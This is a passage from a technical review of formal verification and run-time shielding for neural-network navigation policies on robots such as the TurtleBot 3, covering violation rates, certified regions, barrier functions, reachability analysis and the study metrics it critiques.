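Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli had already tracked the safe rate during training for a TurtleBot 3 with 19 laser readings. The safe rate started high because an untrained robot hardly moves and so breaks few rules. It dropped around episode 25,000, when the success rate was already high, as the policy began to take shorter routes closer to obstacles.

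Larger networks had higher adversarial rates. The figures below are averages for the best four policies of each size, with the spread between them.

| Hidden layers × units per layer | Jumping World | Mapless navigation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 0.09% ± 0.04 | 1.69% ± 1.35 |
| 4 × 128 | 0.12% ± 0.01 | 2.14% ± 1.03 |
| 4 × 256 | 0.17% ± 0.03 | 2.52% ± 1.58 |
| 6 × 256 | 0.20% ± 0.03 | 4.59% ± 0.73 |

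For navigation, only the largest network differs clearly from the others, because the spread in results for the three smaller sizes is greater than the differences between them. The biggest rise in navigation came with two extra layers (4 × 256 to 6 × 256), but in Jumping World it came with doubling the width (4 × 128 to 4 × 256), so the results do not show whether depth or width is the cause. Corsi and colleagues recommend small networks for safety-critical tasks.

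The activation function (the network's non-linear step, a ReLU in the TurtleBot policy) had no consistent effect. Networks with Swish, a smooth variant of ReLU, had the lowest rate in Jumping World (0.02%) but the highest in navigation (2.84%, against 1.85% for ReLU and 1.05% for the hyperbolic tangent). The paper reports no correlation. A narrower reading is that the activation function may matter for a given task, but a result from one task does not carry over to another.

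### From a share of the input space to a probability

Marzari and colleagues interpret the violation rate as the probability of breaking the property. That is correct if every allowed input is equally likely, as they assume in their example of drawing inputs at random. But Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, who introduced the rate in 2020, wrote that some situations are more likely than others, so the rate does not measure the true probability of a violation while the robot does its job.

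Two invented policies show how much the two quantities can differ. Both are checked against the TurtleBot query for an obstacle straight ahead, where the other six beams can take any value between 0.2 and 1.

- Policy A drives into the obstacle whenever the other six beams all read above 0.95. Each beam covers a sixteenth of its range, so the violation rate is (1/16)⁶, or about 0.000006%.
- Policy B drives into the obstacle whenever the beams alternate between far and near. The first, third, fifth and seventh read above 0.6, and the second and sixth read below 0.6. Each of the six conditions covers half of a beam's range, so the violation rate is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%.

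The lidar reports 1 whenever nothing stands within a metre, so A fails every time it approaches a lone post in an open hall. B fails only in front of an obstacle with a gap and another object on each side, which is much less common. Yet A's violation rate is more than 200,000 times lower than B's. If A failed only when all six beams read exactly 1, its violation rate would be zero, because a single combination of six values has no volume. Even a very large uniform sample would almost certainly miss that combination, but a complete verifier would still return SAT, as long as forward leads by the required margin. Counting volume therefore cannot replace the yes-or-no query.

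The Jumping World results suggest that real policies also encounter their bad inputs less often than the volume implies. In Jumping World, every violation is a collision, because the agent moves into an occupied cell. The adversarial rates were between 0.05% and 0.09%. If the roughly 120,000 test actions had all been drawn uniformly from the inputs the properties cover, we would expect about 60 collisions at the lowest rate. The properties apply only next to an obstacle, but even if one action in ten qualified, we would expect six collisions, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.25%. None of the 25 policies collided. The policies apparently steer through parts of the input space where they behave well, which is not surprising, because they trained there.

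To estimate the actual risk, we need two numbers that the violation rate does not contain. The probability that a decision breaks the property is

(share of decisions in which P holds) × (share of those decisions in which the policy violates the property)

Both shares can be estimated from readings recorded while the robot drives. Suppose we take one decision in which P holds from each of 10,000 separate runs, and none of them violates the property. Then, at 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.03% of decisions in which P holds violate the property. If P holds in one decision out of 50, the overall probability of a violation is below about 0.0006% per decision.

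This estimate holds only for the building where the robot recorded the readings and the policy that was driving it. Under a new policy, the robot would take different routes and record different readings, and moving the furniture would also change the readings. The violation rate depends on neither the building nor the routes, so an engineer can compare two policies before either has driven anywhere, but only by the volume of inputs on which they fail.

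## Proving part of the sensor space safe and guarding the rest at run time

Only two of the 780 policies that Amir and colleagues checked passed all six queries, so requiring a flawless policy may leave an engineer with none. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that, of more than 250 policies trained for each of two tasks, none was safe on every input. It proposes using a flawed policy with a run-time shield. Before deployment, an analysis divides the possible inputs into a certified region, where the policy obeys the safety properties, and a remainder. While the robot drives, the shield checks the policy's actions only in the remainder and replaces the unsafe ones.

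### Finding the certified region

Listing all safe inputs exactly is at least as hard as counting them, so *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) relies on sampling. Its method, ε-ProVe, splits the allowed inputs into boxes as the exact count in the previous section does, but replaces the verifier's two queries with 3,500 random points per box. It labels a box safe if the policy obeys the property at every sampled point, and unsafe if the policy violates it at every one. It cuts mixed boxes in half along one input and leaves any that are still mixed at the minimum size out of the certified region. For a navigation policy with 22 inputs and 128 ReLUs, ε-ProVe found 545 safe boxes in about a minute, covering 64.7% of the inputs that the property concerns. An estimate from a million random points put the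 true safe share at about 67.6%, but it doesn't show where the safe inputs are, which a shield needs.

The label "safe" is statistical. If more than 0.5% of a box violates the property, the chance that all 3,500 points miss the violations is at most 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about 2 in 100 million. Even with 10,000 boxes, the chance of making this error at least once is below 0.03%. So we can be very confident that at most 0.5% of each certified box violates the property, but some violations may remain.

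This tolerance matters for inputs that are rare in the sensor space but that a robot often meets. For policy A from the previous section, which drives into lone posts, the chance that any of 3,500 points reveals the flaw is about 0.02%. ε-ProVe would almost certainly certify the whole box, so the shield would be off whenever the robot approached such a post.

### What the shield costs

Verification-guided shielding can close this gap by having Marabou check every box labelled safe. If Marabou finds a violation, the box moves to the remainder. In Particle World, a simple simulated task with 32 ReLUs per policy, this took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy on a cluster with 160 processors. The study skipped this step for mapless navigation, so a flaw like policy A's could go undetected there.

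The remainder may contain many boxes, about 60,000 on average in Particle World, and searching them at every decision takes time, so the method merges neighbouring boxes into larger ones. The merged boxes also cover some safe inputs, which only makes the shield activate more often than necessary.

The table shows the running time of five mapless navigation policies as a multiple of the time without a shield.

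| Policy | Shield always on | Guided shield | Share of decisions with guided shield on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 4.8× | 3.6× | 61.7% |
| 225 | 4.4× | 3.5× | 53.1% |
| 239 | 4.5× | 1.8× | 2.1% |
| 243 | 4.5× | 1.6× | 1.3% |
| 310 | 4.6× | 1.5× | 3.4% |

The saving ranges from about 20% to 71%, although the five policies differ only in the random seed used in training. For the last three, the shield is almost never on, yet the robot still takes 1.5 to 1.8 times as long. Most of the extra time probably goes into checking whether the current input lies in the remainder, which would take about half as long as running the network.

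These ratios compare the shield with a very small network of 64 ReLUs, which needs about 1,400 multiplications per decision. Even 4.8 times that much computation may take negligible time compared with the time a robot needs to move. The saving matters more when the shield has many rules to check, and the study used 1,000 formulas per task.

### A barrier around the unsafe regions

The same enumeration can also list unsafe regions. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) use such a list to keep a robot away from danger in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*. They record the situations in which the policy collides during training and write a safety property by hand for the neighbourhood of each. ε-ProVe then finds the unsafe boxes in these neighbourhoods, and the rest forms the safe set.

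A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero on its border. The controller may only choose movements for which

(rate of change of h) + α · h ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant (the general definition allows other increasing functions of h). Far from the border, h may fall quickly. On the border it may not fall at all, so the robot cannot cross it. Here h is the squared distance to the detected obstacle minus the square of a safe distance.

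Suppose the safe distance is 0.3 m, α is 1 and the robot drives straight at an obstacle D metres away. The rule then limits its speed to (D² − 0.09) / (2D), which is 0.46 m/s at one metre, 0.16 m/s at half a metre and zero at 0.3 m. At every step, an optimiser makes the smallest change to the policy's speed and turning rate that is needed to satisfy the rule, and no change if they already satisfy it.

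The study tested the barrier in simulation on an indoor TurtleBot 3 and a drone boat, using policies from three training methods. Over 100 runs with the barrier in place, none of the policies collided, and all of them reached the target more often than without it. On a real TurtleBot 3, the collision rate fell from 24.9% to zero and the success rate rose from 72.7% to 100%, averaged over ten runs.

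The theory behind these results has several gaps. The printed rule for the TurtleBot includes a term for turning, as if turning moved the robot sideways, but in the study's own motion equations turning changes only the heading. The optimiser could therefore satisfy the printed rule by turning away while the robot keeps driving too close.

The safe distance also looks misprinted. As written, it grows with the squared distance to the centre of an unsafe area, so a robot 3 m from that centre would have to stay 9 m away from every obstacle. The proof that the safe set is valid relies on the false claim that removing a closed set from a compact one leaves a compact set. For example, removing the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 from the interval from 0 to 1 leaves two pieces that are each missing an endpoint. This error is easy to fix, but the proof also ignores how the robot moves, which affects whether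 it can stay inside the set.

### A large model with a small module to verify

Robots that follow spoken or written instructions often use networks far too large for any verifier. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) present FEARL, a design that divides the policy into two parts. A large controller condenses the camera image and the instruction into a context vector, a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small safety module with two layers of 32 units chooses the action from this vector and the safety sensor readings. The verifier analyses only this module.

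For indoor navigation, the safety sensor is a lidar with 11 beams, and the robot can turn left, turn right or move forward. One version of the controller uses a language model and an image model to produce a context vector of 12 numbers, such as the positions of the targets. The other adapts SmolVLA, an off-the-shelf vision-language-action model, to produce a context vector of 16 numbers. In the simulations, both versions receive an overhead view of the whole arena, so only the safety module uses purely local readings.

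The safety properties must hold for every possible context vector. If the controller misinterprets the image or reports a target that isn't there, the vector changes but stays within the same bounds, so the analysis still covers it. Including the context vector increases the input space from 11 dimensions to 23 or 27. The study extended ε-ProVe to handle the extra dimensions and allowed up to 20 cuts in a row. If each cut halves one input, as in the original method, at least three of the 23 inputs keep their full range in every box.

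The table gives the results in simulation. With the shield, no policy violated a property in any of the test runs.

| Task | Certified volume | Success without → with shield | Violations without shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground (2D test) | 99.4% | 100% → 100% | 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% | 1.13% |
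| Outdoor, four-legged robot | 82.7% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% | 0.74% |

Of the two indoor versions, SmolVLA has the larger certified volume, but the shield replaced its actions nine times as often as the other version's, and its success rate fell by 12 percentage points, compared with 2 for the other. Corsi and colleagues expect a larger certified volume to mean less interference by the shield, not more.

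The certified volume is also hard to interpret because the indoor properties concern very few inputs. One of them forbids turning left or moving forward when beams 4 and 5 both read at most 0.2 m. With a range of 3 m, that is 1/15 of each beam's range, or 0.4% of all inputs. If every property requires all its listed beams to be this close, as the notation suggests, the five together apply to less than 1% of the lidar space, and any network, even an untrained one, would satisfy them on the rest. A certified volume of 78.9% of the whole space would then mainly reflect how coarsely the method divides that space. It would measure the policy only if it covered just the inputs where a property applies.

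Under the same interpretation, the properties miss a thin post straight ahead. Neighbouring beams are 18° apart, so a post 5 cm thick and 15 cm away blocks only the middle beam, and no property forbids moving forward in that case. The properties can also conflict. If the three leftmost and the three rightmost beams are all blocked, one property forbids turning left, another forbids turning right, and both forbid moving forward, so the shield has no permitted action.

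### What FEARL's guarantee promises

FEARL guarantees, with probability at least δ, that

(share of steps with a violation) ≤ ρ · d · V

Here V is the certified volume as a share of all inputs, and the study sets δ to 99.99% and ρ to 0.5%.

The probability δ concerns the verifier's random points, not the robot. If we repeated the analysis many times with new points, at most one run in 10,000 should certify a region with too many errors. By the formula for ε-ProVe, 3,500 points per box are enough for this 99.99% confidence with up to about 4,200 boxes. Twenty cuts can produce about a million boxes, which would lower the confidence to 97.5%. For its physical robot, the study used only 100 points per box and still states a confidence of 97.6% for the same ρ. But a box in which 0.5% of the volume is unsafe would pass a 100-point test 61% of the time. The stated figure could rest on a different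 calculation, since errors in individual boxes may average out over the whole region.

The tolerated share of wrong "safe" labels, ρ, is measured by volume. Converting it to a share of the robot's steps requires d, which measures how strongly the robot concentrates on particular inputs. If the robot visited all inputs equally often, d would be 1, and with V = 78.9% at most 0.4% of its steps could be violations. But if the robot works in small rooms where all 11 beams always read below 1.5 m, it uses only 1/2,048 of the lidar space, so d is at least 2,048 and the bound exceeds 100%, which guarantees nothing. For the custom indoor controller, d is infinite, because its context vector encodes the target as one of three fixed codes and the inputs the robot visits therefore have zero volume.

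A similar bound limits how much the shield can reduce the robot's reward. The bound is the number of steps times d times the uncertified volume times the highest possible reward for an episode. For indoor navigation with 500 steps, it is at least 105 times the highest reward, so it cannot explain why the measured drops were small. The zero violations in simulation are better evidence that the shield works, but because they come from test runs, the usual limit of 3/n on the violation rate applies.

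### Can a shield trap the robot?

All three methods check properties of single decisions or of the distance to an obstacle, and none checks for endless loops. The repetition argument still holds with a shield that has no memory, because the policy and shield together choose the same action whenever the inputs are the same.

The shield can create a loop that the policy alone does not have. Suppose the TurtleBot faces an obstacle 18 cm ahead, with the target behind the obstacle. The policy chooses to move forward, but the shield replaces this with a left turn. The way ahead is now free, but the target is 30° to the right, so the policy turns right to face it. The robot is back where it started and repeats both turns forever. Without the shield it would have crashed, so a loop query about the policy alone may return UNSAT.

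An engineer can use a verifier to answer this question for the policy and shield together. In the query for this example, forward must have the highest score when an obstacle is too close ahead, and a right turn must have the highest score after a left turn. The query needs only two copies of the network and the sliding-window equations, so it should take minutes, like the alternating-loop query.

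The barrier can have a similar effect. If the policy drives straight at an obstacle, the turning term in the printed rule is zero, so the optimiser can only reduce the speed. The robot stops and stays there for as long as the policy keeps commanding it straight ahead. The barrier study nevertheless reports that its method helps stuck robots, even in open space. A robot standing still inside the safe set already satisfies the rule, so the barrier can push it only if the robot's position is classed as forbidden.

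FEARL's results show that a shield can add more timeouts than it prevents collisions. An indoor run ends at the target, with a collision or after 500 steps. With SmolVLA, about 17% of runs timed out without the shield and about 32% with it. Prevented collisions can account for only 2.7 points of that increase. Simple back-and-forth loops like the one above can explain only a small part of the rest. The shield replaces every second action in such a loop, so if all the extra timeouts were loops of this kind, it would have replaced several percent of all actions, but it replaced only 1.13%. The shield may instead have steered the robot into situations where the policy gets stuck on its own.

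Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) describe an always-on shield for mapless navigation in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. When the shield enforced only collision rules, many runs that would have ended in a crash instead ended with the robot moving back and forth until time ran out. For a policy without access to its lidar, the shield reduced the collision rate from 78% to zero, but only 40% of runs reached the target.

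They then added a rule against loops. The shield stores the robot's recent positions, headings and actions, rounded to a grid, and blocks any action the robot has already taken in the same place and heading. The policy without lidar now reached the target in 47% of runs, and in 69% when the shield also chose the permitted turn closest to the policy's own. For the four policies with lidar, the loop rule added only two or three percentage points, about as much as the variation between seeds.

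A rule like this can block every action if the memory is long enough. Kim and colleagues therefore check before deployment that some action is always available, a property they call realizability. One setting with a memory of 100 steps caused no problem in 500 test runs, but the check showed that the shield could run out of actions. The setting they used appears to have a memory of 13 steps and 30 cells for actions, although the paper's text gives the two numbers the other way round.

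The rule needs the robot's own position, and it prevents only repetitions within its memory. With a memory of 13 steps, the robot could still drive around the twelve-sided polygon described earlier, which takes 24 decisions. A loop rule can also replace one loop with another. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2024) gives an example rule that forbids two left turns in a row and replaces the second with, for instance, a right turn. A policy that always turns left would then alternate between left and right forever.

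Loop rules are also difficult to combine with certified regions. The robot uses only its current inputs to determine whether it is in a certified region and can switch the shield off. Detecting a repeated action also requires a record of past actions, so the loop rule would have to stay on everywhere, or the verifier would have to certify combinations of inputs and past actions.

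## Checking motion over time with a map or a motion model

The loop queries cannot check the TurtleBot's motion after a forward step, because the readings after that step depend on the unknown surroundings. If engineers know the layout of the room, they can calculate all seven readings from the robot's position and heading.

An analysis can then start from a set of possible positions, work out every reading, action and next position that can follow, and repeat this for each decision. Each round produces a reachable set, which is guaranteed to contain every position the robot could have at that moment. If none of these sets touches an obstacle, a robot that starts in the first set cannot collide during the steps covered.

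### From positions to readings to actions

Take a robot that drives along a straight line towards a wall at 2 m. At position x, its only beam reads r = 2 − x. The policy has a single ReLU and moves the robot forward by

u = ReLU(0.5r − 0.2)

so the next position is x + u. The steps get shorter as the wall gets closer, and the robot never comes nearer to it than 0.4 m.

Suppose we know only that the robot starts between 1.0 and 1.2 m. The reading then lies between 0.8 and 1.0, and the step between 0.2 and 0.3. Adding the smallest step to the smallest position and the largest step to the largest position puts the robot between 1.2 and 1.5 m. The table repeats this calculation for four steps, with all values in metres.

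| Step | Positions before | Readings | Actions | Calculated positions after | True positions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00–1.20 | 0.80–1.00 | 0.20–0.30 | 1.20–1.50 | 1.30–1.40 |
| 2 | 1.20–1.50 | 0.50–0.80 | 0.05–0.20 | 1.25–1.70 | 1.45–1.50 |
| 3 | 1.25–1.70 | 0.30–0.75 | 0–0.175 | 1.25–1.875 | 1.525–1.55 |
| 4 | 1.25–1.875 | 0.125–0.75 | 0–0.175 | 1.25–2.05 | 1.563–1.575 |

After four steps the calculated interval extends past the wall, so the analysis cannot rule out a collision. The possible positions are actually within 1.3 cm of each other by then and more than 40 cm from the wall. The error comes from treating position and action as independent. The lower end of the first interval, 1.2, is position 1.0 plus a step of 0.2, but a robot at 1.0 takes a step of 0.3. The calculation adds another such error at every step.

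The remedy is to track how the action depends on the starting position. If the starting position is x = 1.1 + 0.1z, where z can be anything between −1 and 1, then the reading is 0.9 − 0.1z, the action is 0.25 − 0.05z and the next position is 1.35 + 0.05z. The range of the next position is then exactly 1.3 to 1.4, because the z terms in the starting position and the action partly cancel. A Taylor model generalises this idea by combining a polynomial in variables such as z with a remainder, which is an interval that contains the polynomial's error.

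A ReLU that switches between active and inactive within the input range has a kink, which no single polynomial reproduces exactly. The verification tool in *POLAR* (2021) approximates the ReLU with a Bernstein polynomial, a weighted average of the function's values at evenly spaced points, and adds the approximation error to the remainder. Remainders do not cancel when Taylor models are added or multiplied. *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which two Taylor models have remainders of ±0.1 and ±0.2, their sum has a remainder of ±0.3, and their product has a remainder of ±0.38.

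Rotation also makes the enclosing boxes grow. Suppose an obstacle's position relative to the robot lies somewhere in a small square. When the robot turns by 30°, the square turns too, and an upright box that encloses it must be about 1.37 times as wide. After twelve such turns the true square is back where it began, but if each turned box is enclosed in a new upright one, the last box is about 42 times as wide as the square. Manganaris and colleagues attribute the rapidly growing errors of early tools to this "wrapping effect". *POLAR* limits it by keeping part of the remainder in symbolic form from layer to layer.

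A set of possible positions can also split around an obstacle. If robots that start on the left pass it on the left, and those that start on the right pass it on the right, a single box around both groups covers the obstacle. The analysis then reports a possible collision when none can happen. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) avoids this by working backward from the obstacle. It computes all positions from which the policy could steer into the obstacle and checks whether any of them are in the starting set.

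### Predicting the readings in a known room

In the worked example, the reading was a linear function of the position. This remains true across a whole room if the robot never changes its heading, though the function changes when a beam moves on to a different wall. A beam at a fixed angle φ that meets a wall at perpendicular distance d reads d / cos φ, which is linear in d because cos φ is constant. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* therefore divides the floor plan into regions within which each beam hits only one wall.

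For a room whose obstacles have 12 corners in total, eight beams produced 137 regions, and 298 beams produced 142,487 regions in under 90 seconds. A solver then determines for each pair of regions whether the policy could take the robot from one to the other in a single step. The method marks the regions with obstacles as unsafe, then repeatedly marks every region from which the robot could enter an unsafe one, until it finds no more. A robot that starts in any remaining region stays safe for any number of steps.

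The floor plan also reduces the work of analysing the network. In a network with 32 ReLUs, the same number as the TurtleBot policy, only 11 of the 4.3 billion combinations of active and inactive units could occur within one region of the room, and the solver found them in 2.8 seconds. The calculation was much harder for deeper networks, and took 3.5 hours for a single region when the network had 62 neurons in three hidden layers.

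The fixed heading excludes any robot that steers by turning, including the TurtleBot. Once the heading can vary, the angle φ varies too, and the reading depends on its cosine. Beams almost parallel to a wall then cause the most trouble because their readings are the most sensitive to heading. A beam pointing straight at a wall 0.75 m away hardly changes its reading if the heading shifts by one degree. A beam 80° from that direction reads 4.32 m, and one more degree raises this to 4.79 m.

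### A racing car in a known corridor

*Case Study* applied set-based analysis in 2020 to a robot that does turn, a one-tenth-scale racing car. The car drives through corridors joined by right-angled turns and must stay at least 0.3 m from the walls. A small network receives lidar readings and outputs a steering angle between −15° and 15°, while the motor runs at constant throttle. The researchers trained the networks with DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, and TD3, its more stable successor. They also penalised strong steering on the straights, because smooth policies are easier to verify.

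The analysis covered seven seconds of driving, from a 20 cm wide starting range in one corridor, round a corner, to about the middle of the next. At ten readings a second, that is 70 consecutive decisions, compared with 12 in the longest query for the TurtleBot. The verifier, Verisig, rewrites each tanh unit (a smooth alternative to the ReLU) as a differential equation, so that Flow*, a general tool for motion equations, can use Taylor models to process the network and the car together.

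To keep the errors small, the researchers cut the starting range into pieces of 0.5 cm and analysed each separately. If this failed, they tried 0.2 cm and then 0.1 cm. They gave up on a network that still had no proof after ten hours with the smallest pieces.

| Lidar rays | Algorithm | Units in each of two layers | Networks verified | Average time per piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | DDPG | 64 | 2 of 3 | 1.1–1.6 hours |
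| 21 | DDPG | 128 | 2 of 3 | 4.5–4.7 hours |
| 21 | TD3 | 64 | 3 of 3 | 1.3–2.4 hours |
| 21 | TD3 | 128 | 3 of 3 | 3.8–6.4 hours |
| 41 | TD3 | 64 | 1 of 1, except 2 of 100 pieces | 3.3 hours |
| 41 | TD3 | 128 | 0 of 1 | – |
| 61 | TD3 | 64 and 128 | 0 of 2 | – |

Verisig fully verified 10 of the 16 networks and nearly verified an eleventh. The 10 verified networks all used 21 lidar rays. A full proof covers 40 pieces of 0.5 cm or 100 pieces of 0.2 cm, so it took roughly 50 to 470 hours of processor time. The pieces could run in parallel on the machine's 80 cores. The car's lidar delivers up to 1,081 rays, so even a network with 41 rays uses less than 4% of a full scan.

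Analyzing the networks took only 5% to 20% of the time, and the rest went to the car's motion and the lidar model. If the car's position is uncertain, a ray near a corner may hit either of two walls, and the analysis has to follow each possibility separately. The number of possibilities can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

The second source of failure was sensitivity to the starting position. Verisig could verify two DDPG networks only by splitting the range of starting positions into 0.2 cm pieces. In simulation, these networks took very different routes from nearby starting points. For such networks, the reachable sets quickly become too wide to fit between the walls.

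The five networks without a proof are all listed as unfinished, so whether they would crash the car is undecided. Accumulated error alone can make a reachable set touch a wall, whereas a SAT answer from Marabou comes with an input that anyone can replay.

The proofs also cover only one corner. The car reaches top speed before the end, so its final states lie outside the starting set and the proof does not simply repeat for the next corner. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues handle long routes by dividing the track into segments and training and verifying a controller for each. The lidar model also leaves out reflected rays, which caused crashes on the real car. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) presents a classifier-based model of such faults for verification.

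### Bounding the actions under sensor error

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) combines the two approaches, using set-based analysis for the network and a map for the robot's next movement. Its method, VIA, trains a policy and then checks its safety. A simulated TurtleBot 3 drives through a 10 m by 10 m arena with eight cylindrical obstacles. The policy receives 20 lidar values, the target's distance and angle, and the previous actions, and it outputs a speed and a turning rate. Its hidden layers have only 26 units because larger networks make the Taylor models too imprecise.

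The training limits the number of steps the robot spends within 0.5 m of an obstacle. Most earlier methods limit the average per run, while VIA aims to limit the average over the worst tenth of runs, known as the conditional value at risk. If the robot spends 40 such steps in one run out of 20 and none in the others, the overall average is only 2, but the worst two runs average 20.

With a limit of 10, VIA should penalise this policy more strongly, but the printed update rule appears to lower the penalty. It adds the 90th percentile of the costs, here about 0, to the overall average of 2, and the sum is below 10. VIA's good results in simulation therefore don't show that it enforces the limit on the worst tenth.

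After training, He and colleagues check the policy at the states it visits on recorded runs:

1. Let every input deviate by up to 0.01 from its recorded value.
2. Propagate this box of inputs through the network with an optimised version of *POLAR* by Dong and colleagues. The result is an interval for the speed and one for the turning rate.
3. Take the lowest, middle and highest value of each interval, which gives nine combinations.
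4. Simulate the robot's movement for one control interval under each combination, and check on the obstacle map whether it stays more than 0.4 m from everything.

A state counts as safe if all nine movements pass, and the safety rate is the share of safe states. The check takes about 2.5 seconds per state and nearly four minutes per run, so a run has about 90 states on average.

He and colleagues state that the formal guarantee covers only the bounds on the actions. The collision check tests sampled actions one step at a time and does not prove that the robot stays safe as it keeps driving. The check could also miss collisions caused by actions between the nine samples, but this gap is probably minor because the action intervals for VIA in simulation were on average only 0.019 m/s and 0.087 rad/s wide. If a control interval lasts a tenth of a second, the nine movements differ by about 2 mm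 and half a degree.

The choice of inputs matters more. An error of 0.01 matches the noise that the training algorithm adds to actions, not a measured sensor error. If the inputs are in metres, this error is 10 mm, less than the ±15 mm that ROBOTIS lists for the TurtleBot's lidar at close range.

VIA's policy also takes a cost budget as input. After each training step, the method subtracts any cost from the budget and divides the result by 0.99, so a budget of 4 grows to about 10 over 90 steps without cost. The check keeps the budget at its starting value. Its bounds for later states are therefore valid only if the robot's budget also stays fixed while it drives, or if the policy barely reacts to the budget.

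The check covers a tiny box around each recorded state, whereas Marabou's collision queries cover whole ranges of readings. Covering those ranges with boxes this small is infeasible for the same reason that testing them on a grid is.

### When the safety rate and the collisions disagree

He and colleagues compared VIA with six other training methods. TD3 and its extension TD7 have no safety constraint. SAC-Lagrangian and RCPO (reward constrained policy optimisation) limit the average cost, while WCSAC and CVaR-CPO, like VIA, target the worst runs.

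| Method | Success | Collisions | Average cost | Overall safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 76.7% | 15.0% | – | 98.4% |
| TD7 | 78.0% | 12.0% | – | 95.1% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 64.0% | 36.0% | 3.52 | 94.3% |
| RCPO | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| WCSAC | 88.0% | 12.0% | 1.79 | 95.6% |
| CVaR-CPO | 76.0% | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% |
| VIA | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

RCPO has the lowest average cost but a lower safety rate than VIA. He et al. conclude that the check reveals risks that the average cost misses. But the two costs differ by only 0.35, while each varies by about 1.5, so RCPO may not really have a lower cost than VIA.

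Plain TD3 crashes in 15% of runs and RCPO in 4%, yet TD3 has the higher safety rate. The percentages would fit 9 crashes in 60 runs for TD3 and 2 in 50 for RCPO, so the gap in collisions is uncertain. But even when such a gap is real, the policy that crashes more can have the higher safety rate.

The safety rate can rank policies wrongly because it counts states rather than runs. Suppose a policy crashes in 15 of 100 runs, each run has 90 states, and the check flags only the last two states before each crash. Its safety rate is 99.7%. Another policy never crashes but passes one obstacle per run so closely that the check flags three states in each run. Its safety rate is 96.7%, although it is the better choice.

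Each policy is also tested only on the states it reaches. Runs that end early in a crash contribute few states, while a run that times out contributes 300. A robot that turned on the spot in the open until time ran out would raise its policy's safety rate, because all 300 states would be safe. About 8% of TD3's runs and 6% of RCPO's ended with neither a crash nor an arrival. It is unclear whether these runs explain the reversed ranking, because the study does not report their safety rate separately.

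The safety rate measures how much room the robot keeps along its own routes, with a small allowance for sensor error. It is useful for comparing policies with similar success and collision rates. When policies differ in how often they crash, the collision rate is the more direct measure. VIA leads on both measures, but its lead over TD3 in the safety rate (99.1% against 98.4%) is about as large as the variation between training runs.

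### What a map adds and what it costs

Analysis with a map catches collisions that the sensor-based queries cannot express, such as hitting a thin post that sits between two sensor beams. It compares the robot's positions with the post's position on the map, regardless of the beam readings.

Checking motion over time can also handle routes that mix turns and forward steps, such as the twelve-sided loop that all three loop queries miss. If every position the robot could reach after a certain number of steps is at the target, the robot arrives. The loop queries cannot prove arrival.

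The proof holds only for the room on the map, so the analysis has to start again if someone moves a chair. For a robot meant to work in unmapped buildings, engineers can obtain only one of the two guarantees in advance, an UNSAT answer to a collision query.

A partial solution is to model typical parts of the surroundings instead of one complete layout. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated racing car with 21 lidar rays. The researchers modelled straight, left-turn and right-turn track segments, using a grid of positions and eight headings. The network estimates where the car is, and a separate controller steers. For each position in each segment, the researchers recorded how often the network gave each estimate over 1,000 simulated scans. This turns each segment into a table of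 probabilities for where the car will end up and whether it will fail.

Building the three tables took six minutes, and combining them into tracks takes a fraction of a second. Failure includes hitting the edge and not completing a segment within 30 steps, so a car that circles endlessly also fails. If the car starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%, its probability of failing is at most 6.9% on four right turns in a row and at most 33.8% on four left turns in a row. Given these limits, a designer would retrain the car on left turns before using it on an anticlockwise track.

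These figures are based on simulated scans, so they are estimates and not proofs about the network. They also depend on the assumption that the car always knows which kind of segment it is in.

Watson and colleagues derive a limit on the car's probability of failure on tracks of unknown layout. If the car fails in each segment with a probability of at most ε, and always ends a segment in a state from which the bound ε also holds for the next, it fails within k segments with a probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, whatever their order. With ε = 1%, this limit is 63% for 100 segments, so a useful guarantee over a long drive requires a very low failure rate per segment.

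## Trials on physical robots

A proof about a policy concerns the network's inputs and outputs. On a physical robot, a lidar supplies the inputs and motors carry out the outputs, and both make errors. Besides the barrier trial on a TurtleBot described earlier, four of the studies used physical robots: a TurtleBot 3, a one-tenth-scale racing car, a Clearpath Jackal (a larger four-wheeled robot) and a Hello Robot Stretch 2 (a wheeled robot with an arm).

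### Putting a counterexample in front of the robot

If a verifier returns SAT for a TurtleBot collision query, a tester can recreate the counterexample physically by placing a post on each lidar beam and marking the target. If the robot then drives at the obstacle, the flaw is not an artefact of the encoding.

Amir and colleagues describe their evaluation on the physical robot as extensive, but they do not say how many policies, scenes or runs it involved. They report that policies their method had classified as suboptimal did misbehave, and they summarise the runs in a short video. Their two public archives, the second titled *Artifact for Paper*, are labelled "software", and neither description mentions recordings from the robot. The trials therefore illustrate that the flaws can appear on hardware, but they do not measure how often.

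Measuring how much of the misbehaviour the queries predict would also require testing policies that pass, because a policy that passes every collision query may still clip an object when a wheel slips. The study had 28 policies without a known collision flaw, enough to compare with 28 flawed ones in the same scenes.

### Verified networks that crashed

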